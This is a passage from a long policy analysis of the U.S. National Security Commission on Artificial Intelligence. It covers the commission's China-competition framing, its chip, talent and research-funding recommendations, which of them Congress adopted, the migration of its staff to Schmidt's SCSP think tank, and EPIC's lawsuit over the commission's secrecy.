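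Some of the numbers were also shaky. To support a warning that the best scientists might be avoiding America, the draft said that in 2018, 39% of international students turned down American universities to study at home and 59% did so to study in another country. Taken literally, this means 98% of them refused, which would have left American universities with almost no new foreign students, so the figures must measure something else. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* put the cost of China's technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, citing a newspaper article that quoted an American counterintelligence official.

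The forecast has nevertheless held up fairly well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with the best Western language models and developed training methods that the whole industry now uses. Futurism, citing Stanford University's 2026 survey of the field, reported that China leads in AI publications and citations, received over 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024, and installs industrial robots with AI at nearly nine times the American rate. Patents and papers are poor measures of the capability of a country's best systems, since anyone can file a weak patent. The robot figure is better evidence for the forecast, given how much weight the commissioners put on a productive economy.

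### A White House council and an AI-ready military

The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. At the time, the National Security Council handled security, a separate office handled science, and another council handled the economy. A decision such as whether to let a company sell a chipmaking machine to China involved all three, and each could give the president different advice. The new council would settle such trade-offs in a yearly National Technology Strategy and work with the budget office to match spending to it.

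NSCAI's *Chapter 9* (2021), the action plan, includes a draft executive order that lists nine things the strategy must contain. They range from talent programmes to export controls and research priorities, but do not include testing, reliability or accidents. The order would have required annual reports on whether America was ahead, without requiring any on the safety of its AI.

The other urgent demand was for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *Chapter 3* defined this for the military as basic digital literacy among the troops, plus the networks and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. According to the chapter, information about a target usually passed from a sensor through a series of people to whoever could shoot at it, and software would take over some of those steps. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to set readiness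 goals and design a common network by the end of 2021, and to give up older systems that did not suit this kind of war. VentureBeat reported that they wanted many tasks at the intelligence agencies fully automated by 2030.

NSCAI's *Final Report* justified the hurry to adopt AI by the speed of attacks. Its executive summary said that people without AI could not keep up with drone swarms or with AI-enabled cyber and missile attacks. This is a good argument for defensive software, but a weaker one for using AI "across all aspects" of intelligence work, where an analyst often has hours or days.

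The commissioners also told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". They did not say whether they meant the risk that a project fails and wastes money or the risk that a system fails in the field. Only the first fits their demand for justified confidence before anyone relies on a system. In the January draft they had borrowed a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", which is similarly unclear and would be of little help to an officer with an untested system and a deadline.

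### Talent

Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". The commissioners proposed a Digital Service Academy to train current and future government employees, a civilian reserve of technologists whom agencies could call on, and a digital corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, for specialists already in government. They also wanted Congress to pay for students to learn computing, mathematics and statistics through a new version of the education law it passed in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

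Schools work slowly, however, and the commissioners doubted that those in America could produce enough graduates, so they turned to immigration. In NSCAI's *Chapter 10*, they argued that other countries would find it harder to match America's appeal to skilled immigrants than its money or computers. According to the January draft, the United States had 15 times as many immigrant inventors in 2013 as there were American inventors living abroad.

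The report proposed giving permanent residence to foreigners who earned a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university, had a job offer and passed a security check. It also proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards, then 140,000 a year. Fewer than half of these went to workers, and the rest went to their families. The report also called for new visas for company founders and for people in fields such as AI.

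Immigration suits competition with China better than most policies do, because the United States gains scientists whom China loses. The commissioners reported that 85% to 90% of Chinese students who finished doctorates in America stayed. They accepted that some visitors might take technology home, and proposed special visa checks for researchers with ties to foreign military and intelligence institutions. But they thought broad restrictions would do more harm, partly because American companies would move their laboratories to where the researchers were.

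### Staying two generations ahead in chips

The commissioners proposed staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking by subsidizing factories at home and putting export controls on the machines China would need to build its own. A generation is a step in manufacturing that fits more circuitry into the same space.

The subsidies had more to do with Taiwan than with speed. America no longer made the most advanced chips, and Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of them. The two-generation lead therefore belonged largely to a Taiwanese company. Work said in remarks reposted by WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm, that if China absorbed Taiwan, America could go from two generations ahead to perhaps two behind. Factories in the United States would make the lead harder to lose, though they would not widen it.

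The export controls were meant to slow China down. Chipmakers use lithography machines, which are extremely hard to build, to print circuits onto silicon with light. American companies make much of the other equipment, but key lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. If America alone refused to sell, Chinese buyers could go elsewhere. The commissioners therefore wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt "presumptive denial" for the most advanced lithography machines, under which officials would refuse an export licence unless there was a special reason to grant it.

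The commissioners warned that controls could backfire, because "over-protection" could stifle innovation and hurt American competitiveness. In the action plan, NSCAI's *Chapter 14* (2021), they asked the president to declare that controls would not replace investment. Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later disagreed about the effects. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American machines. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says China set out to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the controls expanded. Both could be right, since the controls could have sped up an existing plan. The criticism that controls backfire also applies best to those America imposes alone, which the commissioners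 had advised against.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2024), another Washington think tank, estimated that China's leading chipmaker was about five years behind Taiwan's. It also quoted an industry analyst who said China was two generations behind, as it had been five and ten years earlier. By that account, the gap already met the commission's target before anyone adopted its advice, and most of that decade came before the American export rules of October 2022. A steady gap could mean that the controls worked a little or that they did nothing.

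### A coalition of democracies

The commissioners wanted to work with allies on more than export controls. They proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies to set technical standards, pay for digital infrastructure in other countries, and resist the use of AI for repression. Governments buying a telephone network or a camera system would then have an alternative to a Chinese one. The commissioners also proposed an international research institute in the United States to attract foreign scientists. They feared that allies who adopted AI at different speeds would find it hard to fight together, so they wanted common standards through NATO and a new partnership between European and Pacific allies.

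The commissioners argued for the coalition chiefly on the basis of democratic values. More recently, analysts have stressed economic scale. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that no single Western country can match China's protected home market and vast factories, so the United States and its partners must pool their demand and production. If so, the coalition matters more than the commissioners supposed, and an American strategy to win alone looks rather hopeless.

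### Where the commissioners held back

The commissioners urged Washington to compete directly with China without completely decoupling in research and business, Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They called this "targeted disentanglement", which meant separating the two countries only in the sectors that mattered most for security. They wrote in the January draft that a wider break could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, and access to markets and capital.

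The commissioners also proposed a regular dialogue with China on science and technology, led by the State Department. The two countries would look for joint projects on climate change, health, food safety and natural disasters, exchange researchers, and share data on equal terms. Talks on military AI would run on a separate track so that other disputes would not interrupt them. NSCAI's *Chapter 4* called on American officials to use those talks to explain how unsafe systems could start a conflict by accident, and to urge China to test its systems rigorously. The commissioners accepted that safer Chinese weapons would be good for America, which is an exception to the logic of a race. Neither track covered severe harm from frontier models, though the science dialogue could have taken it up if both sides agreed.

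Civil liberties were another limit. The commissioners condemned China's use of AI to watch and repress its Uyghur minority, but noted that over half of the world's advanced democracies also used AI surveillance. They asked for better auditing of government AI, more openness about its use, and a way for people affected by an agency's system to seek redress. These safety measures aimed to prevent misuse and would slow some agencies down. They also had a competitive purpose, because America could hardly offer the world a democratic alternative to Chinese surveillance if it did much the same at home.

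The commissioners were less clear about how far the state should intervene in the economy. They denied wanting a state-directed economy or a five-year plan, but Schmidt and Work dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy" and compared what they wanted to the building of the interstate highways.

### Does talk of a race speed it up?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Work was based, praised the report on the day of its release. Its *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called the report the "opening salvo" in an effort to write a national technology strategy. At a CNAS (2021) panel that week, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more concerned with what military competition in AI might cause, including the spread of drones that could serve as weapons of mass destruction.

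Critics of the race framing argue that it helps create the danger it describes. If American leaders say they must win, Chinese leaders have more reason to hurry, and both sides have less time for testing. The commissioners described much of this themselves. Besides warning about the pressure to field untested weapons, they wrote in NSCAI's *Chapter 4* that competition could favour designs that react faster, leaving people less time to intervene. They did not ask whether a national campaign to win would add to this competitive pressure.

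Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper, makes the fullest version of the criticism and names the commission, Schmidt and SCSP among those who spread the idea. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article's main evidence concerns China's aims. China's chief national AI plan is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses instead.

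Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping President Biden's policy. That tie would give Transformer a motive to criticize the idea of a race less harshly, so it is little reason to distrust the criticism.

This criticism weakens the claim that China is sprinting towards AGI, but it does much less damage to the 2021 report. The commission said little about general AI, and in the January draft it expected many of the most important effects to come from putting existing systems to use. It feared that China would do this well enough to build a stronger economy and army, and it wrote that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon". A Chinese plan to put AI into every industry is close to what it feared. The criticism does apply to the commission's talk of winning, because a contest over who uses a technology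 best has no end point, and a country can be ahead in one part of it and behind in another. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds that China could gain an advantage by giving away its models and learning from their use in factories, even if American companies kept the better models.

The commissioners replied in the report itself that the competition had already begun and that America would be in more danger if it stayed out. They wrote that for America to face an enemy with AI while using none itself would be "an invitation to disaster". That is a good answer to someone who wants America to give up military AI, but few of these critics do. America can build defences, test them and talk to China without declaring that it must win.

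So much depends on how China would behave if Americans talked differently, and there is little evidence about that. China published its plan to lead the world in AI a year before Congress created the commission, so the commissioners didn't start the race. But they wrote in the January draft that a computer's victory over a human champion at the board game Go had "shocked other nations into action", and a large American programme to win the race could probably do the same. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, gave Transformer a more direct example. In 2025 a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's remark about a later document, but it describes the kind of effect the critics predict.

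Some scholars still defend the race framing. In *The Washington Quarterly*, Brandon Kirk Williams (2025) describes China as "a peer competitor in AI" and wants the whole United States to adopt the technology without "undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks". The commissioners also wanted fast adoption, but they were more careful and treated testing as a condition of it.

### What the authors believed

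The reasons the commissioners gave show what they were willing to sign and what they thought would persuade their readers, but are weaker evidence of their motives. Congress had told them to study competitiveness and was likely to listen to a warning about China. Sacks told Transformer that there is an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A commissioner who wanted more green cards for purely economic reasons would have had every incentive to call immigration "a national security imperative", as the January draft does.

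Schmidt had made much the same case about China outside the commission, in his essay with Allison, which is some evidence that he believed it. But he was trying to influence policy there too, and the essay isn't evidence of what the other 14 commissioners believed.

Better evidence comes from recommendations that would make little sense if the commissioners did not believe their rationale. More green cards, better schools and more research money would be good for America even if China did not exist. But persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop sales of lithography machines to China would deprive friendly countries of valuable exports, mainly to slow a rival down. The commissioners' fear of China was therefore probably sincere, at least about chips.

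## What the commission asked for in money and law, and what was adopted

The commissioners gave dollar figures for much of their advice and wrote some of it as draft legislation, so readers can compare what they asked for with what Congress passed.

### Doubling the research budget

NSCAI's largest request was for non-defence AI research and development (R&D). *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) asked Congress to double federal spending on it every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, which would have been close to federal spending on biomedical research.

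NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists yearly sums of $2 billion in 2022, then $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion, which add up to $62 billion. The plan was fragile because more than half of the money fell in the last year. If Congress had followed it for four years and then stopped, it would have provided $30 billion.

The action plan calls for doubling funding each year from a baseline of $1 billion in 2020, which would have produced $2 billion in 2021 and $32 billion by 2025. The commissioners had asked for $2 billion in 2021 in their first set of recommendations, but the final report's table starts the same schedule a year later, with $2 billion in 2022.

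In their letter, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI R&D "a modest down payment". The figure made headlines, but they did not explain how they reached it. It is probably a yearly rate, not a total. The commissioners also wanted the Defense Department to be spending $8 billion a year on AI R&D by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Adding the $32 billion for civilian research in 2026 gives exactly $40 billion. On this reading, the government would spend $40 billion a year by the end of the plan, with the civilian part totaling $62 billion over five years.

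The commissioners wanted $51 billion over the same five years for a proposed National Technology Foundation, which would turn scientific results into usable technology, plus $30 million to set it up. This makes the total harder to state. Adding the foundation's money to the $62 billion would count some of it twice, because the foundation was one of the agencies that would spend the AI research budget. But not all of its money could have come from that budget, because the foundation would have received $5 billion in 2023, when the whole civilian AI budget was $4 billion. The foundation was to cover eight fields, including biotechnology and quantum computing, and the commissioners did not say how much of its money was for AI.

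Congress fell far short of the target. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI R&D in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, about a fifth of the $16 billion in the plan. That is more than three times the 2020 baseline, but not all of the growth is due to the commission. NSCAI noted in March 2020 that President Trump's budget already called for doubling this research by 2022. The commissioners wanted the first doubling sooner, followed by four more.

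The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (May 2024) encouraged senators to draft emergency spending to close the gap between current spending and the level the commission recommended.

### The price of safety

The funding table contains 63 priced requests. Seven of them concern testing, technical standards or officials responsible for the safe use of AI.

| Request | Who would receive the money | Amount |
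|---|---|---|
| AI test beds | NIST | $25 million |
| Responsible AI leads, each with two support staff | Security agencies and armed services | $21.5 million |
| Grants for scholars to join international work on data and technical standards | State Department | $5 million |
| A government-wide AI standards team | NIST and six other agencies | $3.3 million |
| Public diplomacy on AI standards | State Department | $2 million |
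| Independent centres to test security AI that could affect people in America | NIST | $1.2 million |
| Grants for smaller businesses to join international standards work | Small Business Administration | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$59 million** |

Together, these yearly sums equal about 3% of the civilian AI research request for 2022 and less than 0.2% of the request for 2026. The four standards items, worth $11.3 million, count as both safety and competitiveness measures, because the commissioners also wanted standards that favoured democracies over China. Preventing misuse is also a safety aim, so including four requests for countering disinformation and improving cyber defence would add $120 million to $140 million.

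The commission put no price on most of its safety advice. The responsible AI leads are the only item from Chapter 7 in the table. The table has no line for the Pentagon's new testing methods or test ranges, research on human-AI teaming, NIST's metrics and tools, or audits and appeals. It also has no entry for Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons.

The 3% ratio of safety funding to research funding is a poor measure of how much the commissioners cared about safety, because important proposals could need little money. The Technology Competitiveness Council, which was to run the whole national strategy, would have cost $2 million. The proposed export controls on chipmaking machines were clearly important too, but had no price. A rule that stops the Pentagon from fielding a system until it passes a test could cost very little and hold up a programme worth billions.

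The $59 million also leaves out any safety research that the $62 billion would fund. The action plan lists 11 priority areas for the new research money, and three of them are testing, robustness and risk assessment. The testing research would include better ways to "explore, predict, and control" the behaviour of AI systems, so that they do not cause unexpected harm when engineers combine them. If agencies had divided the $62 billion equally among the 11 areas, those three would have received about $17 billion.

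But NSCAI did not specify how to divide the research budget among the items on its list. The same list includes systems that act with minimal supervision and "more general AI", so an agency could have followed the plan while spending hardly anything on testing. The commissioners were more specific elsewhere, setting aside $150,000 for the administrative costs of an international research institute. They could have reserved a minimum share of the research budget for testing, and their not doing so is better evidence that testing was a low priority than the small sums in the table.

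### Draft law and the defence act for 2021

The AI commissioners turned their recommendations into draft legislation from the start. Their recommendations of March 2020 included a funding table and an appendix of legislative language. In July they added proposals to reform the Pentagon's management of research and strengthen export controls, as Samp and Chambliss (2020) described. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, advises future commissions to draft legislation too, based on the experience of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cybersecurity.

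They also had a good legislative vehicle in the defence authorisation act, one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. Supporters of a small proposal can attach it to this bill, which is almost certain to pass. The act for fiscal year 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report.

Some of its provisions look very much like the commission's work. In March 2020 the commissioners proposed adding computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer can follow, to the aptitude test for military recruits. They also proposed an AI course for the government's human resources staff. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, wrote in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that the ideas Congress adopted included evaluating recruits' computational thinking and training human resources departments. Probably few other people were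 pressing for either, so the commission very probably caused them. Both are competitiveness measures, meant to help the government adopt AI faster.

The act also ordered the Pentagon to take steps to ensure that the AI it buys is developed ethically and responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The commissioners had made a similar request, that agencies assess whether they had the right mix of experts for buying AI, so they probably influenced this safety measure too.

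The commission shares credit for the larger provisions. The National AI Initiative Act, passed as part of the same law, set up the National AI Initiative Office, which opened on 12 January 2021, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). The law also created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own. The commission had proposed such a task force in March 2020, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) claims "a leading role" in shaping that legislation. Both can be true, so it is safest to say only that the commission supported the idea. In a later submission, Stanford HAI was still urging the government to "establish and fund" the resource.

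The law's most important safety measure instructed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The commissioners wanted NIST to do this sort of work, but the agency had already published a plan for AI standards in August 2019, according to a NIST report to Congress. That was seven months before the commission's first formal recommendations, so some version of the framework would probably have appeared without the commission.

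### The defence act for 2022

The commissioners spent their last months trying to get the final report's recommendations into the next defence act. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that they had about six months to see agencies carry out some of the "low-hanging fruit". According to Jim Langevin's office, a House committee voted by voice to adopt 11 amendments based on the commission's recommendations. Langevin, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on military technology, had sponsored the amendments with the Republican Elise Stefanik.

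President Biden signed the act on 27 December 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, it required the Pentagon to set goals and performance measures for using AI, make contracting with leading AI companies easier, provide technology courses for generals and admirals, and study whether to share military data with outside developers. These are competitiveness measures, and testing comes up mainly as one purpose of a planned digital infrastructure.

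Section 247 of the act is the clearest case of the commission's influence, because it deals with the commission's own final report. Congress told the defence secretary to review the report and state whether the Pentagon intended to implement each recommendation that concerned it, giving either a plan or a reason for refusing. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* records that officials also had to brief Congress at least once a year on their progress and its funding. The Pentagon had to respond to all of these recommendations, including those on safety, but did not have to adopt any of them.

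### Chips and export controls

The funding table contains six requests for microelectronics totaling $34 billion, including $15 billion in grants for factories. The total is close to the "perhaps $35 billion" in the letter by Schmidt and Work. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, more than the commission had asked for.

The chip subsidies would probably have passed without the commission. Congress had authorised them in the 2021 defence act, before the commission's final report came out, and by 2022 a worldwide chip shortage had shut down car factories. The chip companies also wanted the money. The commissioners added a national security argument and a bipartisan endorsement.

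The science half of the act shows why a law authorising money is weak evidence that the money will be spent, because Congress must also pass a separate appropriation to provide it. The act authorised about $16 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2025, but a group of former defence officials later had to ask for that money in AAU's *Letter from National Security Leaders to Administration and Congressional Leadership*. Congress also declined to create the independent National Technology Foundation and instead gave the National Science Foundation a technology directorate.

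On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The commissioners had recommended coordinating controls on the machines with allies, and *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) repeated that request to Congress. But the American government acted first, and the Dutch and Japanese governments followed in 2023.

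There is less evidence of the commission's influence here than for the defence acts. Officials wrote the rules without a vote in Congress, so no amendments name the commission. American officials had also been pressing the Dutch government since 2019 to withhold ASML's most advanced machines, before the commission had recommended anything. The commission strengthened the case for a policy that officials were already pursuing.

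The table below gives a rough judgement on each of the main items.

| Measure | The commission's likely part | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Computational thinking test and human resources training | Caused it | Competitiveness |
| Steps towards buying responsibly developed AI | Probably helped cause it | Safety |
| National AI Initiative Office | Supported it | Competitiveness |
| Task force on a research resource | Supported it, along with Stanford | Competitiveness |
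| NIST risk framework | Supported it, but likely anyway | Safety |
| Pentagon reports on the commission's advice | Caused it | Both |
| Chip subsidies | Supported them, but likely anyway | Competitiveness |
| October 2022 export rules | Supported them, but likely in some form anyway | Competitiveness |

The items that the commission most clearly caused are small, as one would expect, because a proposal to spend billions attracts other supporters and nobody can say whose support was decisive. The adopted items lean towards competitiveness, as the commission's requests did, but Congress chose which requests to adopt. Even if the commissioners had asked for twice as many safety measures, legislators might still have picked the proposals about China and chips.

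### Counting what was adopted

Published counts of the commission's successes differ widely. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), the commission said in September 2021 that the 2021 defence act included over 19 of its recommendations. Rigler later put the number at 19. The Batch credited the commission with ideas in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The writer may have confused laws with provisions or proposals.

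*AI National Security Commission Presents 80 Recommendations in Interim Report* (Edwards, 2020) counts 80 recommendations in the October 2020 document, of which 19 is 24%. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* puts the number in the final report at more than 60, but that total can't be used to calculate a success rate because the final report did not exist when Congress passed the 2021 act.

Congress and the executive branch had implemented about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024, according to a later estimate. The figure is plausible but poorly supported. One of the documents cited for it, the Stanford HAI summary of the 2022 defence act, contains no such count and describes a law signed three years earlier. The estimate also doesn't list the recommendations it counts as implemented, so readers cannot check whether it treats a task force as a research resource, or authorised money as appropriated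 money.

Such choices can change the answer a great deal, as they did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Its successor organisation, CSC 2.0 (2024), reported that about 80% of the commission's original 82 recommendations were fully implemented or nearly so. CyberScoop reported an earlier count of all 116 recommendations, in which 42 were fully implemented and 36 were "nearing implementation". The success rate in that count was 36% or 67%, depending on whether the second group is included. A recommendation could qualify as nearing implementation if a law carried out part of it or if it had a clear path to approval.

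The cyber commission's 80% and the AI commission's 20% are not a fair comparison of their effectiveness, because the second figure may use a stricter definition and the AI commissioners asked for tens of billions of dollars. The two bodies are also credited with some of the same results. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the AI commission's concerns. CyberScoop lists that bureau's replacement among the results of the cyber commission's work.

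All these percentages count a course for human resources staff the same as a $62 billion research plan. A short list of the large proposals that failed, such as the civilian research target and the National Technology Foundation, would better show how much the commission changed.

### Government testing in 2025 and 2026

Continuous testing depends more on permanent staff than most of the commission's proposals do, because someone has to rerun the tests whenever a system or its use changes. The government has gone backwards on testing staff in at least one respect. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a staff cut of about half at the Pentagon's operational testing office, which judges whether weapons of all kinds work in realistic conditions. The office had fewer than 100 people before the cut.

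The Pentagon runs some tests that compare AI models on set tasks, but outside companies lead them as pilot programmes, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. It recommends common safety thresholds for purchases, tests throughout a model's life, and attempts to break a system before deployment. Much of this repeats what the commissioners asked for in 2021, which suggests the Pentagon had not made it routine.

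NIST has kept working on TEVV standards, but in a more limited role than the commission wanted. In its 2025 outline for an international testing standard, NIST planned to write a first draft and hand it to standards bodies. If they take it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor, and others will have to keep the standard current because NIST does not expect to maintain it. International agreement may be worth that loss of control, since companies would rather follow one standard than several.

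The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Many of them aim to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and policies for its use of AI. One creates a committee of senior officials to work out, among other things, how the department should evaluate AI, a policy the Pentagon had still not settled five years after the commission's final report. Such a committee costs little and could matter a great deal if it can block a purchase.

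## Who staffed and paid for the work, and the disputes over secrecy and conflicts of interest

Schmidt's new think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, hired a good part of the commission's trained staff. Taxpayers had paid for their work until October 2021, and Schmidt's family foundation paid for it after that.

### The move to SCSP

NSCAI's final report listed 44 staff members and 23 interns. SCSP's *Generative AI*, published in September 2023, listed 46 executives and staff, along with 18 research assistants. Twenty of the 46 had worked for the commission or helped it: 17 as staff members, two as interns, and one, Greg Grant, as an outside contributor.

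| Part of the commission's staff | Names in 2021 | Also at SCSP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 5 | 5 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 | 2 |
| Operations and legal | 6 | 4 |
| Senior advisers | 2 | 0 |
| Research and analysis | 29 | 6 |
| **Total** | **44** | **17** |

Nearly all the people who ran the commission and dealt with Congress moved to SCSP, but most of the researchers did not. One likely reason is that some of the staff were on loan. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending civilian and military personnel, who had jobs to go back to. Comparing the two lists, which were made two and a half years apart, also misses anyone who joined SCSP in 2021 and left before the 2023 report.

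According to SCSP's biographies, the senior staff did much the same jobs there as they had at the commission. Ylli Bajraktari went from executive director to chief executive. Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, became chief operating officer, and Angela Ponmakha, its director of operations, became chief of staff. Michael Lueptow went from general counsel to legal director, and Tara Rigler still ran communications. Brandon McKee and Jenilee Keefe Singer, who had handled relations with Congress, took charge of government affairs.

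Rama Elluru provided some continuity on safety too. Elluru, a patent judge on loan from the Patent and Trademark Office, had worked on responsible AI at the commission and became SCSP's senior director for governance and intellectual property. But Jessica Young, who wrote the commission's framework for responsible AI with Horvitz, is not on the 2023 list. SCSP kept more of the commission's skill at getting proposals through Congress than of its research staff.

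### Schmidt's foundation and Rockefeller's example

SCSP is a limited liability company within the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a family-led nonprofit that also funds it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. Schmidt is the chair. Work and Thornberry joined him on the board of advisors, along with Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump. As advisers, they normally can't overrule the company's owner.

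This gave Schmidt a much stronger position than he had at the commission. He leads SCSP, and his family's fund could close it. At the commission he was one of 15 members. Members of Congress and cabinet secretaries appointed the other 14, and the money came from the defence budget.

SCSP modeled itself on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which had a similar structure. Nelson Rockefeller, an heir to the Standard Oil fortune and later vice president, launched that project, and Henry Kissinger ran it before directing American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Kissinger endorsed SCSP in its launch statement, warning that without analysis and urgent action "our destiny will be shaped for us".

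Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in the 2023 report that Rockefeller's group had sought answers to the challenge of the Soviet Union. They then called competition, meaning competition with China, SCSP's "organizing principle". That statement is better evidence of SCSP's priorities than the source of its money, because an organisation with that purpose will mostly propose competitiveness measures whoever pays for it.

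EPIC calls SCSP "a privatized version" of the commission, which is largely right about the staff. The public also lost access, because nobody can use the open-government laws to obtain SCSP's emails or attend its meetings. EPIC also says that an SCSP blog post dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling", but this is an opponent's description of a single post, so it is weak evidence about SCSP as a whole.

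### Where the commissioners and other staff went

Seven of the 15 commissioners, including Schmidt and Work, have had roles at SCSP. Of the other five, Darby, Horvitz, Griffiths and Clyburn appear in a list of current and former expert advisers, and Moore co-chaired the task force behind the 2023 report. The list also includes six of the commission's outside contributors and the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Ben Horowitz.

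The list has 43 names, mostly former intelligence and defence officials, investors, executives and academics. Horvitz and the philosopher David Danks have worked on responsible AI, but nobody on the list became known for studying severe harm from frontier models. SCSP covers many technologies besides AI, so it had reason to seek other kinds of expertise, but its leaders would have had to go outside their usual circle to hear the case for worrying about loss of control.

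Jason Matheny, the commissioner who had studied existential risks, is not on the list. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. In 2022 he became chief executive of RAND, a large policy research organisation.

Some of the staff also held government posts close to the commission's subjects. PJ Maykish, an Air Force colonel, led classified research for the commission until 2021. That year, according to SCSP, he set up the China technology competition portfolio at the National Security Council. He then joined SCSP, where he developed its approach to American technology leadership until 2025. Keefe Singer was senior AI policy adviser at the Commerce Department for NIST, the agency that the commission wanted to supply testing standards. Her biography does not say when she held the post.

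Maykish worked on the same idea at the commission, then at the White House, and then at SCSP, so he could bring it to each place without anyone having to lobby for it. His career doesn't show that the White House adopted the commission's view of China, since officials there may have hired him because they already agreed with it.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked almost entirely in private in its first year. EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019, asked the commission itself on 11 September, and sued 16 days later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named the commission, Schmidt, Bajraktari and the Defense Department as defendants.

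EPIC relied chiefly on two laws, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already has. FACA generally requires a committee that advises the government to announce its meetings, let the public in and make its papers available without waiting for a request. EPIC wanted the commission's drafts, minutes, studies and working papers, and access to its future meetings. EPIC was mainly worried about privacy, and complained that the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings with no public sign that it had considered privacy.

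Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined in October 2019 to order immediate processing of the requests, but on 3 December he ruled that FOIA applied to the commission. Congress had set up the commission as an independent "establishment" "in the executive branch", and FOIA's definition of an agency includes any such establishment. The government asked McFadden not to read FOIA literally, a request he compared to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The defence act that set up the commission also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FOIA, so Congress knew how to exempt a commission when it wanted to.

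The government then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA, and that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees. FACA does not cover a committee made up only of such employees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments on 1 June 2020. McFadden reasoned that the members of a temporary commission must be temporary employees. They also worked only intermittently, since the full commission met every other month and all of them had "day jobs". SCSP's biography of Ponmakha credits her with ensuring that the commission complied with FACA, but until this ruling the government argued that it did not have to.

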